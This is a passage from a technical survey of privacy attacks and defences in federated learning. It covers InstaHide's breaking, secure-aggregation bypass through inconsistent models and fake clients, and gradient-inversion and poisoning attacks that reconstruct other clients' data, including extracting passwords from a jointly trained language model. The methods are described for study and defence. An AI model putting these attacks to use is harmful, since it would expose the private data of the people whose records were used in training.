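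2. This does not yet win the game, because the two datasets follow different rules. The attacker therefore considers two more datasets. One contains only outdoor animals, labelled 1, and indoor objects, labelled 0. The other contains only outdoor objects, labelled 1, and indoor animals, labelled 0.
3. These form a path from data labelled by the animal rule, through the two special datasets, to data labelled by the opposite rule. On the first leg every label fits the animal rule, on the middle leg every label fits the outdoor rule, and on the last leg every label fits the opposite of the animal rule.
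4. The attacker's test gives different results at the two ends of the path, so at least one leg must account for a third of the difference.
5. The attacker goes along that leg by replacing one record at a time with another that has the same label. There are n replacements, so at least one of them accounts for 1/n of the leg's share. The datasets just before and after it differ in one record, and the attacker can name them in the game.

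If δ is the probability that training fails to reach 51 percent accuracy, the theorem gives the attacker an advantage of at least (0.99 − 2δ)/3n. The printed proof has some slips, though none changes the 1/n rate. It uses 1,000 test images, with which the attacker would recognise a 51 percent accurate model only about 74 percent of the time. About 17,000 would be enough, and the attacker can draw as many as it likes. The last line of the calculation omits the division by n. The proof also measures the difference between two probabilities, which is twice the game's advantage, so the guaranteed excess over 1/2 is (0.99 − 2δ)/6n. Finally, the proof moves along a leg by changing the proportions of a random blend, whereas replacing records one at a time leads directly to the single-record pair.

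### How much leakage usefulness requires

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the theorem guarantees the attacker a success rate of only about 50.0003 percent. A real attacker could do little with that advantage over guessing, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, because a longer key doesn't reduce 1/n.

A simple method shows that the success rate the theorem guarantees the attacker could not be much higher. The method picks one record at random and releases the animal rule if the record's label fits it, or the opposite rule if not. The released rule is perfectly accurate whichever of the two rules the data follow, but changing one record changes the output with probability at most 1/n, so the attacker wins at most 1/2 + 1/(2n) of the time. Richer learning tasks may force more leakage, but the theorem doesn't show this.

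A definition for federated learning must therefore allow some leakage if the attacker can use the model, as AnoFel does with γ. With 100 records, the theorem implies that γ must be at least about 0.0017, far below the 0.231 that differential privacy allows at ε = 1. The theorem rules out perfect hiding but is compatible with strong differential privacy.

The theorem also applies when only a trained model is released. Carlini and colleagues define encoding broadly enough to include training, with the trained model as the encoded dataset. The attacker then skips the training in step 1 and tests the model directly. Encrypting the updates or hiding them in a sum cannot remove this leakage, because it comes through the released model.

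The argument fails if the attacker cannot run the model. With fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any computation on encrypted data, a server can train on ciphertexts and produce an encrypted model that only the key holder can use. Ordinary federated learning rarely offers this protection, because clients receive the model in usable form.

### One encoding and many labelling rules

The second theorem concerns the instance game, and its bound doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The theorem requires a model that can predict an image's label from the encoding with more than 50% accuracy. It also requires many labelling rules unrelated to one another, and an encoder that works the same way whichever rule the model has to learn. The attacker must be able to run the encoder and the learning method, and to draw images from the same distribution.

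Suppose there are 100 such rules, and the attacker trains a model for each that is 75 percent accurate on encodings. Carlini and colleagues suggest that this accuracy is plausible when an encoding mixes two images. Half the time the two images have the same label and the model can be right nearly always, and otherwise it can only guess. The attacker then runs all 100 models on an encoding. On average, about 75 of the predictions match the true labels of an image that went into the encoding, but only about 50 match those of an unrelated image. The attacker can therefore compare the predictions with the labels of one of its two candidates to judge which candidate was encoded.

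In general, the attacker's test gives the right signal more often than the wrong one by at least 0.99 − e/g, where e is the models' error rate on encodings. The value g is chosen so that, for any fixed list of labels, 99 percent of images disagree with the list on at least a fraction g of the rules. In the example, e is 0.25 and g is 0.38, so the attacker wins at least 67 percent of the time, however many images the client has.

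Unlike the first theorem, the second does not carry over to a released model, because the attacker needs an encoding of an individual image. It also fails if the encoder may depend on a single labeling rule, since an encoder that replaces every image with its correct label is perfectly useful and hides everything else. For that case, Carlini and colleagues prove only the weaker result that either the attacker can distinguish encodings or someone can efficiently extract a nearly perfect classifier from the encoding method.

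### How the challenge fell

Huang and colleagues had invited attacks by publishing 5,000 encodings, made by encoding each of 100 private images 50 times. According to the *InstaHide Challenge* (2020) page, they mixed two private images with four public ones in each encoding (k = 6) and also released the mixed labels. With two private images per encoding, each private image appears in about 100 encodings.

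Carlini and colleagues first took the absolute values of the encodings' pixels. They then trained a neural network on other images to judge whether two encodings share a private image. The network was 91 percent accurate, and they ran it on every pair of encodings in the challenge. Their program built a group from each encoding by repeatedly adding the encoding most similar to those already in the group, then merged overlapping groups until 100 remained. A second network compared each encoding with four members of a group together, which raised the accuracy to 96 percent. Finally, a matching algorithm assigned every encoding to exactly two private images.

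The labels revealed the mixing weights. Each pixel of each encoding therefore gave an equation with two unknown private values and an unknown contribution from the public images. The public images change from one encoding to the next, so the attack treated their contribution as random noise and searched for the private pixel values that minimised this noise. A small network then corrected the colours. The recovered pictures scored 0.90 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. The attack took two GPU-hours and two CPU-hours, after ten GPU-hours of preparation.

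The attack doesn't search through combinations of public images, so the estimate of 10¹⁴ doesn't apply to it. Raising k doesn't help either, because a sum of more public images behaves more like the random noise that the attack assumes. The attack also shows how distinguishing can lead to reconstruction. A single judgement that two encodings share an image doesn't reveal the image, but about 12.5 million such judgements were enough to sort the encodings and recover all 100 images.

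Carlini and colleagues found a separate flaw in the software, which drew its random signs from a generator with only 2³² possible starting values. They tried every value in 120 CPU-hours, recovering the original signs and raising the similarity to 0.98. They could not have recovered the signs if the software had released absolute values instead.

They also attacked images that had been encoded only once, with k = 4. A network predicted the missing signs, and the program then searched for public images that resembled the mixture and subtracted them. The attack identified all three public images in 69 percent of cases. However, the attacker had the complete public collection of only 9,900 images. A collection of millions of randomly cropped pictures would make the search harder.

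### When the attacker sees only gradients

In an updated version of *InstaHide*, Huang and colleagues reply that the attack works only in the scheme's "most vulnerable application", where attackers see the encodings themselves, whereas in federated learning they would see gradients. In the slides *How to allow deep learning on your data without revealing your data*, they add that the attack's running time grows with the cube of the number of private images, and that attacking CIFAR-10 would take more than 2,000 GPU-hours. They replace their original conjecture with a weaker one, that recovering the images always takes more than cubic time. They also accept that learning on encrypted data conflicts with classical definitions of security, and hope that InstaHide conceals most of what a picture contains beyond its label.

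The distinction between encodings and gradients is fair, but *InstaHide* had suggested that clients with little computing power could send their encodings to the server. The reply also weakens the original security argument, in which Huang and colleagues reasoned that training is safe if the encodings are. Breaking the encodings doesn't prove that training is unsafe, but it removes the reason they gave for trusting it.

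Four of InstaHide's designers and a fifth colleague later tested the gradient scenario in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021). They reconstructed encodings from gradients, then decoded them with the method of Carlini and colleagues. They gave the attacker unrealistic help, including the mixing weights and which private images were in each mixture, and used a weaker version of InstaHide without public images. With 32 images per gradient, the recovered images were distorted but still showed vague structures from the originals. When clients also set the smallest 90 percent of gradient entries to zero, the recovered images became almost unrecognisable, but accuracy fell from 93.4 to 86.1 percent.

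They estimated that recovering one image from a client with 5,000 would take 934 GPU-hours, compared with a quarter of an hour without InstaHide. For a client with 500,000 images, it would take 4.2 million GPU-hours. But this attack must recover the whole dataset to recover any one image, so the 934 GPU-hours would recover all 5,000, at about 11 minutes each. The estimates are also based on attacks known in 2021 and don't rule out a faster one.

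### Later variants and weaker goals

Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, found that clients could defeat the original attack by shifting, rotating or cropping each image before encoding it, which reduced the accuracy of the original type of similarity network to 71 percent. They then broke this variant too, using one network that focuses on the centre of each image, which brought the accuracy back to 92 percent, and another that aligns and cleans up the encodings. Their attack needs far fewer than 50 encodings per image.

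Using fewer encodings is a limited defence. *InstaHide's Sample Complexity When Mixing Two Private Images* (Baihe Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) models images as random Gaussian data and proves that about n log n encodings contain enough information to recover all n private images, but it does not provide a fast way to recover them.

Another approach is to keep the encoder secret. *PEOPL* (2023) draws an encoder at random for each data owner. It argues that the impossibility result doesn't apply, partly because the result assumes an encoder with information about the labelling rule, but the first theorem assumes an encoder without that information. A better reason is that a model trained on secretly encoded images may work only on images encoded in the same way, so an attacker without the encoder cannot test the model. An encoding oracle would then matter again, because the attacker couldn't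 compute the encodings alone.

Other researchers have given up on indistinguishability and try to guarantee only that nobody can reconstruct the input accurately. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng et al., 2023) derives a lower bound on the average error of any reconstruction, but the bound falls to zero if the encoder adds no noise. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) extends the approach to encoders without noise that consistently discard some of the information in the input.

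Such a bound can coexist with serious leakage. For example, an encoder that deleted half of every medical scan and released the other half unchanged could still have a large minimum error.

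## Secure aggregation and a server that sends chosen models

InstaHide scrambles the data before training, whereas secure aggregation leaves training unchanged and hides each client's update from the server, which learns only the total. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known protocol and proves that the server learns only the total even if it cheats. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows how a server can make that total equal to one client's update. The two results don't conflict, because the proof takes the updates as given, while the attack changes the models that clients use to compute them.

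### Masks that cancel in the total

Suppose a third client, C, joins A and B with the record (1, 3). At w = 1 its gradient is −4, so the three gradients are −12, −6 and −4, which add up to −22. The protocol uses arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, as a clock does at twelve. If that number is 100, the clients write −12 as 88, −6 as 94 and −4 as 96.

Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask between 0 and 99, which one client adds and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B agree on 37, A and C on 81, and B and C on 59.

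| Client | Gradient, modulo 100 | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | + 37 + 81 | 6 |
| B | 94 | − 37 + 59 | 16 |
| C | 96 | − 81 − 59 | 56 |

The server adds 6, 16 and 56 and gets 78, which stands for −22, and it learns nothing else about the gradients. For any three gradients that add up to −22, exactly 100 of the million possible combinations of three masks produce the numbers 6, 16 and 56. These numbers are therefore no evidence for −12, −6 and −4 over, say, −2, −10 and −10.

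Real updates contain millions of numbers, so exchanging whole masks would use a lot of bandwidth. Instead, each pair of clients agrees on a short random seed, and both expand it into the same long mask. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that with 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit numbers per update, a client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

Phones often disconnect, which leaves masks uncancelled. If C drops out before sending its number, the server gets 6 + 16 = 22 instead of 82, which represents −18. To allow for this, each client splits the key used to generate its masks into shares in advance and distributes them among the other clients. Any t shares can be used to rebuild the key and remove the leftover masks.

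But then a server could falsely report that C had dropped out, collect the shares, and unmask C's number when it arrived. Each client therefore adds a second mask, generated from its own seed, and distributes shares of that seed too. For any one client, the others reveal either the shares that remove its paired masks or the shares that remove its own mask, but never both.

### Simulating what the server sees

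Bonawitz and colleagues define security by simulation. A simulator is a program that receives the total but not the individual updates, and must produce a fake record of everything the server sees during the protocol. The protocol is secure if no feasible computation can tell the fake record from a real one. The server could then have produced the record itself from the total, so it learns nothing more from the real one. In the three-client example, the simulator picks two numbers at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to 78.

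The server may also collude with fewer than t clients. The simulator then receives those clients' updates and the total of the other clients' updates. One theorem covers honest-but-curious parties, and another covers a server that lies about which clients have dropped out or sends false messages.

The theorem about a cheating server requires a public-key infrastructure, which lets clients verify one another's identities. Without it, the server could impersonate all of A's partners and compute A's masks. The clients also sign a list of who is still taking part, so that the server can't give different clients different lists. If t is just over two thirds of the clients and fewer than a third collude with the server, the total always includes inputs from at least a third of the clients.

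This definition implies security in a guessing game where the attacker chooses two sets of updates with the same total. The records from both sets look like the same simulation, so the attacker can't tell which set was used. Functional encryption games that let the attacker learn the output work the same way.

The definition guarantees nothing if the totals differ. An attacker who knows the gradients of B and C can subtract them from the total to get A's, even when the protocol works perfectly. *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* studies a game of this kind, in which the server guesses which of two updates a client submitted in a single round. It treats secure aggregation as a form of differential privacy for each update and measures how much protection that gives.

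Totals can also reveal data to an attacker who has no candidates in mind. *SRATTA* (2023) recovers records using only the combined models, then groups those from the same client. The attack applies to models whose first layer is fully connected, so each neuron in that layer receives every input value.

Several totals together can reveal more than a single total. If B and C train again at w = 1 without A, their total is −10, and subtracting it from −22 gives A's −12. *Gradient Disaggregation* extends this idea to thousands of clients, using device analytics to work out who took part in which round. Pasquini and colleagues object that this attack requires the server to keep the model fixed and the clients to reuse the same data, and that it fails when phones take part only once.

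### Making the total depend on one client

The attack by Pasquini and colleagues needs only one round. The server sends the ordinary model to one target and sends everyone else a model that produces a gradient of zero whatever data they hold.

A small change to the one-parameter model makes this possible. Suppose the model predicts wx when wx is positive and 0 otherwise. This function, called ReLU, is common in neural networks. The gradients at w = 1 are the same as before, because all three predictions are positive. At w = 0, every prediction is 0, and every gradient is also 0 because training software treats ReLU as flat at 0.

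The server sends w = 1 to A and w = 0 to B and C. With the same masks as before, A sends 6, B sends 0 − 37 + 59 = 22, and C sends 0 − 81 − 59, which wraps around to 60. The total is 88, which stands for −12. The masks cancel as they should, and the server has A's update.

In a real network, the server can set the weights of a layer to zero. It needs no accomplices and no knowledge of the clients' data, and the attack works equally well with any number of clients. Once the server has isolated a client's update, it can try to reconstruct the data from it, just as it could without secure aggregation. Each round exposes one client's update, so reading the updates of n clients takes n rounds.

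The other clients could easily notice that their gradients are zero everywhere. Pasquini, in *Privacy Preserving Collaborative Machine Learning*, calls the attack "trivially detectable" by such clients if they are looking for it. The target sees nothing wrong because it received a normal model.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a less conspicuous version that tests whether the target's data includes a particular record. The server disables only two parameters out of hundreds of thousands in the models it sends to the other clients. It trains the target's model so that the same two parameters have a nonzero gradient only if the record is in the batch. The server can then learn from the total for those two parameters whether the target used the record.

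They tested this on a small image-recognition network with three image collections. The server needed some images of the same general kind for training, but they could come from a different collection. The test was about 99 percent accurate for batches of up to 128 images, and more than 96 percent in the worst configuration. It never missed an image that was present, and its false alarms were caused by images that resembled the one the server was looking for.

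### The server's choice of model as an oracle query

Both attacks also work if a trusted third party collects the updates and tells the server only their total, so a better protocol for computing the same total can't stop them. The theorem of Bonawitz and colleagues still holds during an attack, because a simulator given the total of 88 can produce numbers that look just like 6, 22 and 60.

The gap is in what the definition covers. It treats the updates as inputs that the server can't influence. In federated learning, client i computes its update g(Dᵢ, wᵢ) from its data Dᵢ and from the model wᵢ that the server sends. The server therefore has access to an oracle that accepts a list of models and returns

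g(D₁, w₁) + g(D₂, w₂) + … + g(Dₙ, wₙ).

In honest training, all the models on the list are the same. If the server can choose each one separately, a single query isolates a client. In a game where A holds either (2, 5) or (2, 4), the server sends w = 1 to A and w = 0 to everyone else. The total is −12 or −8, so the server's advantage is 1/2, the maximum on that scale. Unlike the attacker who subtracts known updates, the server doesn't need to know anything about the other clients.

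Pasquini and colleagues (2022) note that the designers of secure aggregation claimed security only for the aggregation, not for federated learning as a whole. In the paper's published abstract, they blame "incorrect usage of secure aggregation and lack of parameter validation". AnoFel's game has no query for choosing models. AnoFel's server posts each model on a public board, where all clients can read the same version.

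One remedy is for clients to compare the models they received before they reveal anything. They must sign their messages because the server relays them. The comparison can add a round of communication, during which phones may disconnect. Pasquini and colleagues also propose computing each mask from both the shared seed and the received model, which adds no extra round. If A has w = 1 and B has w = 0, their masks differ and don't cancel, so the server gets a meaningless number.

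The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) likewise recommends checking that all clients have the same model. Such checks are hard to use in asynchronous federated learning, which combines updates computed from different versions of the model. They also don't prevent the server from sending the same manipulated model to everyone.

### Fake clients and missing noise

Noise offers some protection even when the models differ. If every client adds a share of noise to its update, B and C still add theirs when their gradients are zero, so the total that exposes A also contains everyone's noise. (Noise that the server is supposed to add is no help, since a cheating server can leave it out.)

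Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning*, get around secure aggregation with fake clients. The server selects one real client and fills the rest of the round with devices it controls, which send zeros and add no noise. The sum then contains only the target's update and the target's own share of the privacy noise. In a round of 100 clients, the standard deviation of that share is about a tenth of what the target would need to protect itself alone.

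One experiment had 50 clients with 20 images each. When every client except the target was fake, the server could separate out most of the target's images, although they were noisy. The proportion is 87 percent in the results table but 95 percent in the text. It fell to 40 percent with ten real clients in the round and to zero with 40.

This attack breaks the 2017 theorem's assumption that only a limited number of clients collude with the server. The model-inconsistency attack stays within that limit. Clients cannot easily check whether the limit holds, and a public-key infrastructure may not help, because the server can register its fake clients before training starts.

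### Recovering thousands of records from one client

Once the server has isolated an update, how much it can learn depends partly on the model it sent. In *Cutting Through Privacy*, Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) designed models that let the server reconstruct every record exactly in batches of up to 4,096. The earlier attack they used for comparison failed on batches of 64.

Their method targets neurons in the first layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of a record's values and responds only if the sum exceeds a threshold, which the server sets through a parameter called the bias. Dividing the gradient for a neuron's weights by the gradient for its bias gives the exact record if only one record activated the neuron, or a mixture if several did.

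The server separates the mixture by moving the threshold. Suppose a client has two single-value records, 2 and 5. With the threshold at 4, only the second record activates the neuron. If the gradients are 15 for the weight and 3 for the bias, the server divides 15 by 3 and recovers the 5. With the threshold at 1, both records activate the neuron, and the gradients might be 17 and 4. Subtracting the first pair of gradients leaves 2 and 1, so the other record is 2. The subtraction works because the server sets up the rest of the model so that moving the threshold doesn't change the contribution of a record that still activates the neuron.

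Since the server doesn't know where the records lie, it searches for them over several rounds, choosing new thresholds after seeing earlier answers. This closely resembles a chosen-plaintext attack with adaptive queries. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the thresholds "hyperplane queries" in *No More Guessing*. They report that the 2025 attack could recover 1,024 ImageNet photographs in ten rounds, but that when two records were too close together, it could give wrong results without the attacker knowing. Their new version includes a test that confirms when exactly one record lies between two thresholds.

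Both attacks assume that the client computes a single gradient over its whole dataset, takes part repeatedly and uses the model without inspecting it. The first layer must be fully connected and use ReLU. The server needs to know the range of the data but doesn't need any sample records. A hospital that trains on tables of patient records in every round would be a better target than a phone. If the hospital used secure aggregation, the server would first have to isolate the hospital's update using one of the methods above.

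### Whether clients would notice

Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that attacks by malicious servers aren't a serious threat to practical systems, because an attack can't be both highly effective and hard to detect. Some attacks insert an extra layer into the model, which standard software rejects or ignores. Others set weights by hand and leave obvious patterns.

The hardest case for their argument is SEER, an attack that produces its manipulated model through training and so leaves no such patterns. It can extract an image from a batch of 512. Wang and Li reply that SEER relies on batch normalization, which makes each image's gradient depend on the rest of the batch and which most modern networks no longer use. They add that clients usually take many training steps before sending an update, and that these steps overwrite the server's changes.

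They also propose a check that clients can run before training. The client takes five training steps on 128 of its records and looks for abnormal changes in the layers that attackers usually target. In their main results, which cover one attack on one image network, some scores under attack reached almost 100 billion, while an honest model's scores stayed below 4,000 throughout training. The check took less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card and would probably take longer on a phone.

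The objection about training steps also applies to the attacks of Diana and colleagues, which need a single gradient. A client that inspected the model might also notice many neurons with identical weights but different thresholds. However, models for tabular data often begin with a fully connected layer, so the server wouldn't have to insert one.

The check is less useful against model inconsistency, because the target may receive an unaltered model. The other clients would have to detect the attack and withdraw, which would protect the target because the server can't recover a total when too few clients finish the protocol. But fake clients would not withdraw. The less conspicuous attack by Pasquini and colleagues might also escape the check, because they placed its two parameters in a type of layer that Wang and Li don't monitor.

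A more basic problem is that the check would run in the client software. Boenisch and colleagues point out that the company operating the server usually writes this software too, and that users can't inspect it. A company determined to read its users' data could therefore change the app. A check in the app is more useful against an intruder who has taken over the server, or an employee who can change the model but not the app. But Boenisch and colleagues consider collusion between employees realistic, because in many companies two or three people can approve a change to the code. They also expect a malicious server to send manipulated models in only a few rounds, so that the model still trains normally.

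The server needs no unusual access to send chosen models, since it sends a model in every round. Adding fake clients takes more effort, but Google researchers have added 189 of them to the training of the Gboard keyboard for a study. Relying on the theorem about a cheating server while assuming that the same server always sends honest models would also be inconsistent. If the server is only honest-but-curious, these attacks don't arise, and secure aggregation provides the guarantee that Bonawitz and colleagues proved.

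Boenisch and colleagues conclude that users should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise to protect themselves on their own. Adding that much noise greatly reduces accuracy. With 100 clients, the noise in the total would be about ten times as large as it would be if the clients shared the job of adding it.

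## A client that submits chosen updates and watches the shared model

A client has less power than the server because it can't send each participant a different model and never sees another client's update. But it can submit any update it likes, and it later receives a shared model that reflects what it submitted. Of the real participants in federated learning, this client is closest to the attacker in the chosen-plaintext game, who also chooses inputs and sees only their public effect.

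### What a client can ask

Suppose a dishonest client, M, joins A, which holds (2, 5), and B, which holds (1, 4). The server averages the updates of n clients and uses a step size of η. If M submits the number u when the shared model is w, the next model is

w′ = w − (η/n)(u + G(w)),

where G(w) is the sum of the honest clients' gradients at w. M knows everything in this equation except G(w), so it can solve for it.

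Suppose three clients train with a step size of 0.1, starting at w = 1, and M submits 0. The honest gradients, −12 and −6, move w to 1.6, from which M works out that G(1) = −18. M wants the next model to be w = 3 but doesn't yet know G(1.6), so it assumes −18 again and submits −24. G(1.6) is actually −12, so w only reaches 2.8, but M can now calculate G(1.6) and choose its next update more accurately.

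*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) describes how a client that wants to corrupt the model can steer it this way. The client needs to know only the step sizes, the two latest models and its target. The paper also converts the attack into a choice of training data, which would suit a client whose software prevents it from sending arbitrary numbers. In the example, M can produce −24 at w = 1.6 by training normally on the record (1, 13.6).

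M can therefore choose its queries, repeat them and adapt them to earlier results, as the chosen-plaintext game allows. M chooses the model to which the clients apply their data, much as an attacker on encryption chooses a message, and the clients' data take the place of the hidden key. The other clients compute G(w) before M's update reaches them, so under plain averaging M needs one round to move the model and another to see how they respond.

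An encryption oracle also stays the same after each query, whereas M's query changes the shared model for everyone. M can't repeat a query on the same model unless it steers the model back. Other clients move the model at the same time, which is why M missed its target. If the server selects different clients for the next round, or the clients train on different batches, G changes too. M also gets few queries, because it can make at most one in each round it joins.

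In this example G is a straight line, so two rounds of ordinary training reveal all of it, including the totals of x² and xy, and steering the model adds nothing. Steering can help when there is noise. If noise with a standard deviation of 4 is added to each sum, two models 0.6 apart give the slope of G, which is 10, with an error of about 9.4. Steering the models 6 apart reduces the error to 0.94. Clients can limit this gain by clipping their gradients, as AnoFel's clients do.

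### Fake images that draw out real ones

The idea of a client that influences training to learn about its peers goes back to *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017). A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The attacker uses the shared model as the discriminator, so the generator can learn to imitate images the attacker has never seen.

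Suppose the victim has pictures of the digits 1 and 3, and the attacker has only 1s.

1. Both train normally until the shared model is reasonably accurate.
2. The attacker downloads the model and trains its generator to produce images that the model classifies as 3s.
3. It gives these images a false label, as if they belonged to an extra class, and trains its local model on them.
4. It uploads the resulting update.
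5. The victim's next round of training has to separate its real 3s from the fake ones, so its update carries finer detail about what a 3 looks like.
6. The attacker downloads the new model, improves its generator and repeats the process.

Hitaj and colleagues compared this with a passive version that left out the false labels. After 50 epochs per participant, the active attack produced visibly clearer digits, but they did not quantify the difference. The generator began to work well once the shared model was about 80 percent accurate. In another test, 40 honest participants each held photographs of one person, and a 41st participant with no data of its own reconstructed a recognisable face.

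The generated images resemble a class but are not copies of training records. If every image in the class shows the same person, this resemblance is enough to reveal that person's face, but if the class contains 6,000 pictures of horses, the attacker learns only that it contains horses. In a dataset game, the attack could distinguish Alice's photographs from Bob's, but probably not two collections of horses that differ in one picture. Hitaj and colleagues accept that whether their results count as a privacy violation depends on the data.

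They also argue that differential privacy for single records is sound but inadequate here, just as encryption secure only against chosen-plaintext attacks is inadequate against an active attacker. By this comparison, a client that interferes with training is stronger than a chosen-plaintext attacker, because it also manipulates the process whose result it reads.

### Recovering records instead of lookalikes

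Later attacks try to recover the training records themselves. Wei, Zhang and colleagues proposed one in *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning* (2023) and detailed its threat model in *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* (2025). The attacker controls some of the clients and targets a class of records, since it doesn't know which individual records the other clients hold. It submits updates that make the shared model perform badly on that class. When honest clients train the damaged model, records from the class produce unusually large gradients, which stand out in the next change to the model. The attacker then searches for an input that would produce such a gradient.

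This works because raising the model's error on the targeted class increases that class's share of the batch gradient. As a rough calculation, suppose a batch of 32 records contains one from the targeted class, and each record's gradient is proportional to the model's error on it. If every error is 0.01, the target contributes 3 percent of the total. Raising the target's error to 0.99 while the others stay at 0.01 increases its contribution to 76 percent. Wei and colleagues report recovering images from batches of 32 even when the attacker knew nothing about how the data were distributed, while earlier attacks produced only noise.

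*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) calls this kind of attacker a "maliciously curious client". A Byzantine participant may send anything, usually to ruin the model. The maliciously curious client uses the same freedom to reconstruct its peers' data, by manipulating its own gradient and comparing the shared model over two consecutive rounds. The experiments used ten clients and two datasets of small images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the paper gives a theoretical argument for the case of more clients.

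*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* reports that standard defences may increase the leakage. These defences include privacy measures that clients apply to their own updates and robust aggregation, in which the server tries to limit the effect of outlying updates.

Robust aggregation could do this if, for example, the server used the median of the three gradients instead of the average. If M submits 1,000, the median of −12, −6 and 1,000 is −6, which is B's gradient. If M submits −1,000, the median is −12, which is A's. M can therefore choose which client's gradient to learn, whereas averaging would reveal only the sum of the two. Its choice takes effect in the same round. In a large network, a median taken separately for each parameter would mix values from different clients, but some robust rules, such as the basic form of Krum, select one client's whole update.

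### How much the choice adds

*Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data* shows that an honest-but-curious client, which manipulates nothing, can reconstruct other clients' images from consecutive updates to the shared model. Wilson sharpens the reconstructions with diffusion models, which generate realistic images. This makes the reconstructions easier to recognise, but some of the detail may come from the diffusion model rather than the victim's data.

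The best measurement of what active interference adds comes from *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2023), which considers users who jointly train a language model, for example to complete sentences in emails. One user tries to extract the others' phone numbers or passwords by giving the model the beginning of a sensitive passage. The attack succeeds if the model completes the passage exactly.

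The attacker saves the shared model from each round, because intermediate versions can leak more than the final one. A client's text may affect the model strongly in the round when that client takes part, and the effect may then fade as other clients train. This gives a participant an advantage over someone who only gets the finished model.

Rashid and colleagues found that sensitive text mainly changes a few layers near the end of the model. In the active version of the attack, the client alters those layers during training so that the model memorises more. This raised the best reconstruction rate from 63 to 71 percent, which means most of the attack's success came from watching the rounds rather than submitting chosen updates. Both figures are the highest across their tests, so they don't show what a typical user would lose.

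### The final model compared with a client's messages

*Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024) tested the seemingly natural assumption that the public effect of updates reveals much less than the updates themselves. Four clients trained a small network on US census records to predict income as a number. The attacker knew each record's income and every other feature except gender, which it tried to infer.

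One attacker read the messages between the server and a client and looked for the combination of genders whose gradient was closest in direction to the client's update. This became harder as the client's dataset grew, because each record made up less of the update. Accuracy fell from 60 percent with 64 records to about 50 percent, no better than guessing, with 256.

Another attacker had only the final shared model. For each record, it tried both genders and chose the one for which the model predicted the income more accurately. This worked at least as well as reading the client's messages.

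Diana and colleagues prove a guarantee for this second method when the model is linear and the hidden attribute is 0 or 1. If E is the model's mean squared error on the client's records and θ is the weight that the model gives the attribute, the attacker's accuracy is at least

1 − 4E/θ².

Changing the attribute moves the prediction by θ, so the attacker can choose wrongly only if the model's error on that record is at least θ/2. If θ is 10 and E is 5, the attacker is right at least 80 percent of the time. If θ is still 10 but E is 25 or more, the formula gives no guarantee. A model fitted closely to one client's data therefore reveals more about that client than a model that averages over everyone.

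This is also why the experiment doesn't show that a client's messages contain less information than the final model. An attacker who reads the messages also sees the shared model and could use the second method on it, or do better by using that method on the models the client sends back. On Louisiana census data divided among ten clients, attacking the returned models was 75 percent accurate, compared with 60 percent for matching gradients. In the four-client experiment, attacking a model trained only on the target's data would have been up to 30 percentage points more accurate than attacking the shared model.

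Access to updates is therefore still stronger, but an attacker who uses it badly can lose the advantage. The result also depends on the task. In preliminary experiments on classification, Diana and colleagues found that matching gradients worked better than attacking the model.

For someone designing a defence, how well an attacker does with the weaker access matters more than the ranking. Secure aggregation would block the attacker who reads one client's messages, but not the one who tests the final model. However, the second attacker may mostly be using a general pattern, such as a difference between men's and women's incomes, that it could have learned from other people's data. In that case, staying out of the training wouldn't protect a client's records.

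### Statistics from seized clients

Many reconstruction attacks require knowing roughly what the data look like. *BlindFL* (Gronberg, Saebo and colleagues, 2025) describes a realistic way to find out, in which an attacker takes over some of the clients for several rounds and uses their datasets to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the data as a whole. The attacker knows nothing about the other clients' data beyond what it can learn from the seized datasets. The attack the paper tests needs both numbers because image-recognition software usually rescales pixel values by them before training.

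These estimates are easy to make when clients hold similar data. With 100 independent records, the error in the estimated mean is typically about a tenth of the standard deviation. The estimates are less reliable if the clients' data differ, for example if the seized hospital treats children and the target treats adults. Some attacks also require the statistics of the particular batch on which another client trains, which the seized data don't reveal.

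BlindFL encrypts updates on their way to the server, but every client can decrypt the new shared model, so encryption doesn't stop this attacker. As a defence, each client sends only some of the layers of its model. To test this, Gronberg and colleagues generously assumed that the attacker could extract the exact gradient of one private image from the shared model, except for the missing layers. The reconstructed images became much worse as clients sent fewer layers, and the researchers recommend sending at most two-thirds. Sending fewer layers reduced accuracy only slightly. When each client sent 20 percent of its model, accuracy was 98.4 percent on MNIST and 75.9 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.8 and 78.7 percent for the full model.

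The test used one reconstruction method, which searches for an image that matches all the available gradients. An attack that needs only the first layer would still work whenever the server requested that layer from the target.

When each client sends fewer layers, fewer clients contribute to each layer, so their individual updates are less hidden. In the runs with two clients, each part of the new model came from only one of them, so the other could read that part exactly as it was sent, without any attack. With ten clients each sending half of the model, five contribute to every part instead of ten.

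### Many clients, noise and random selection

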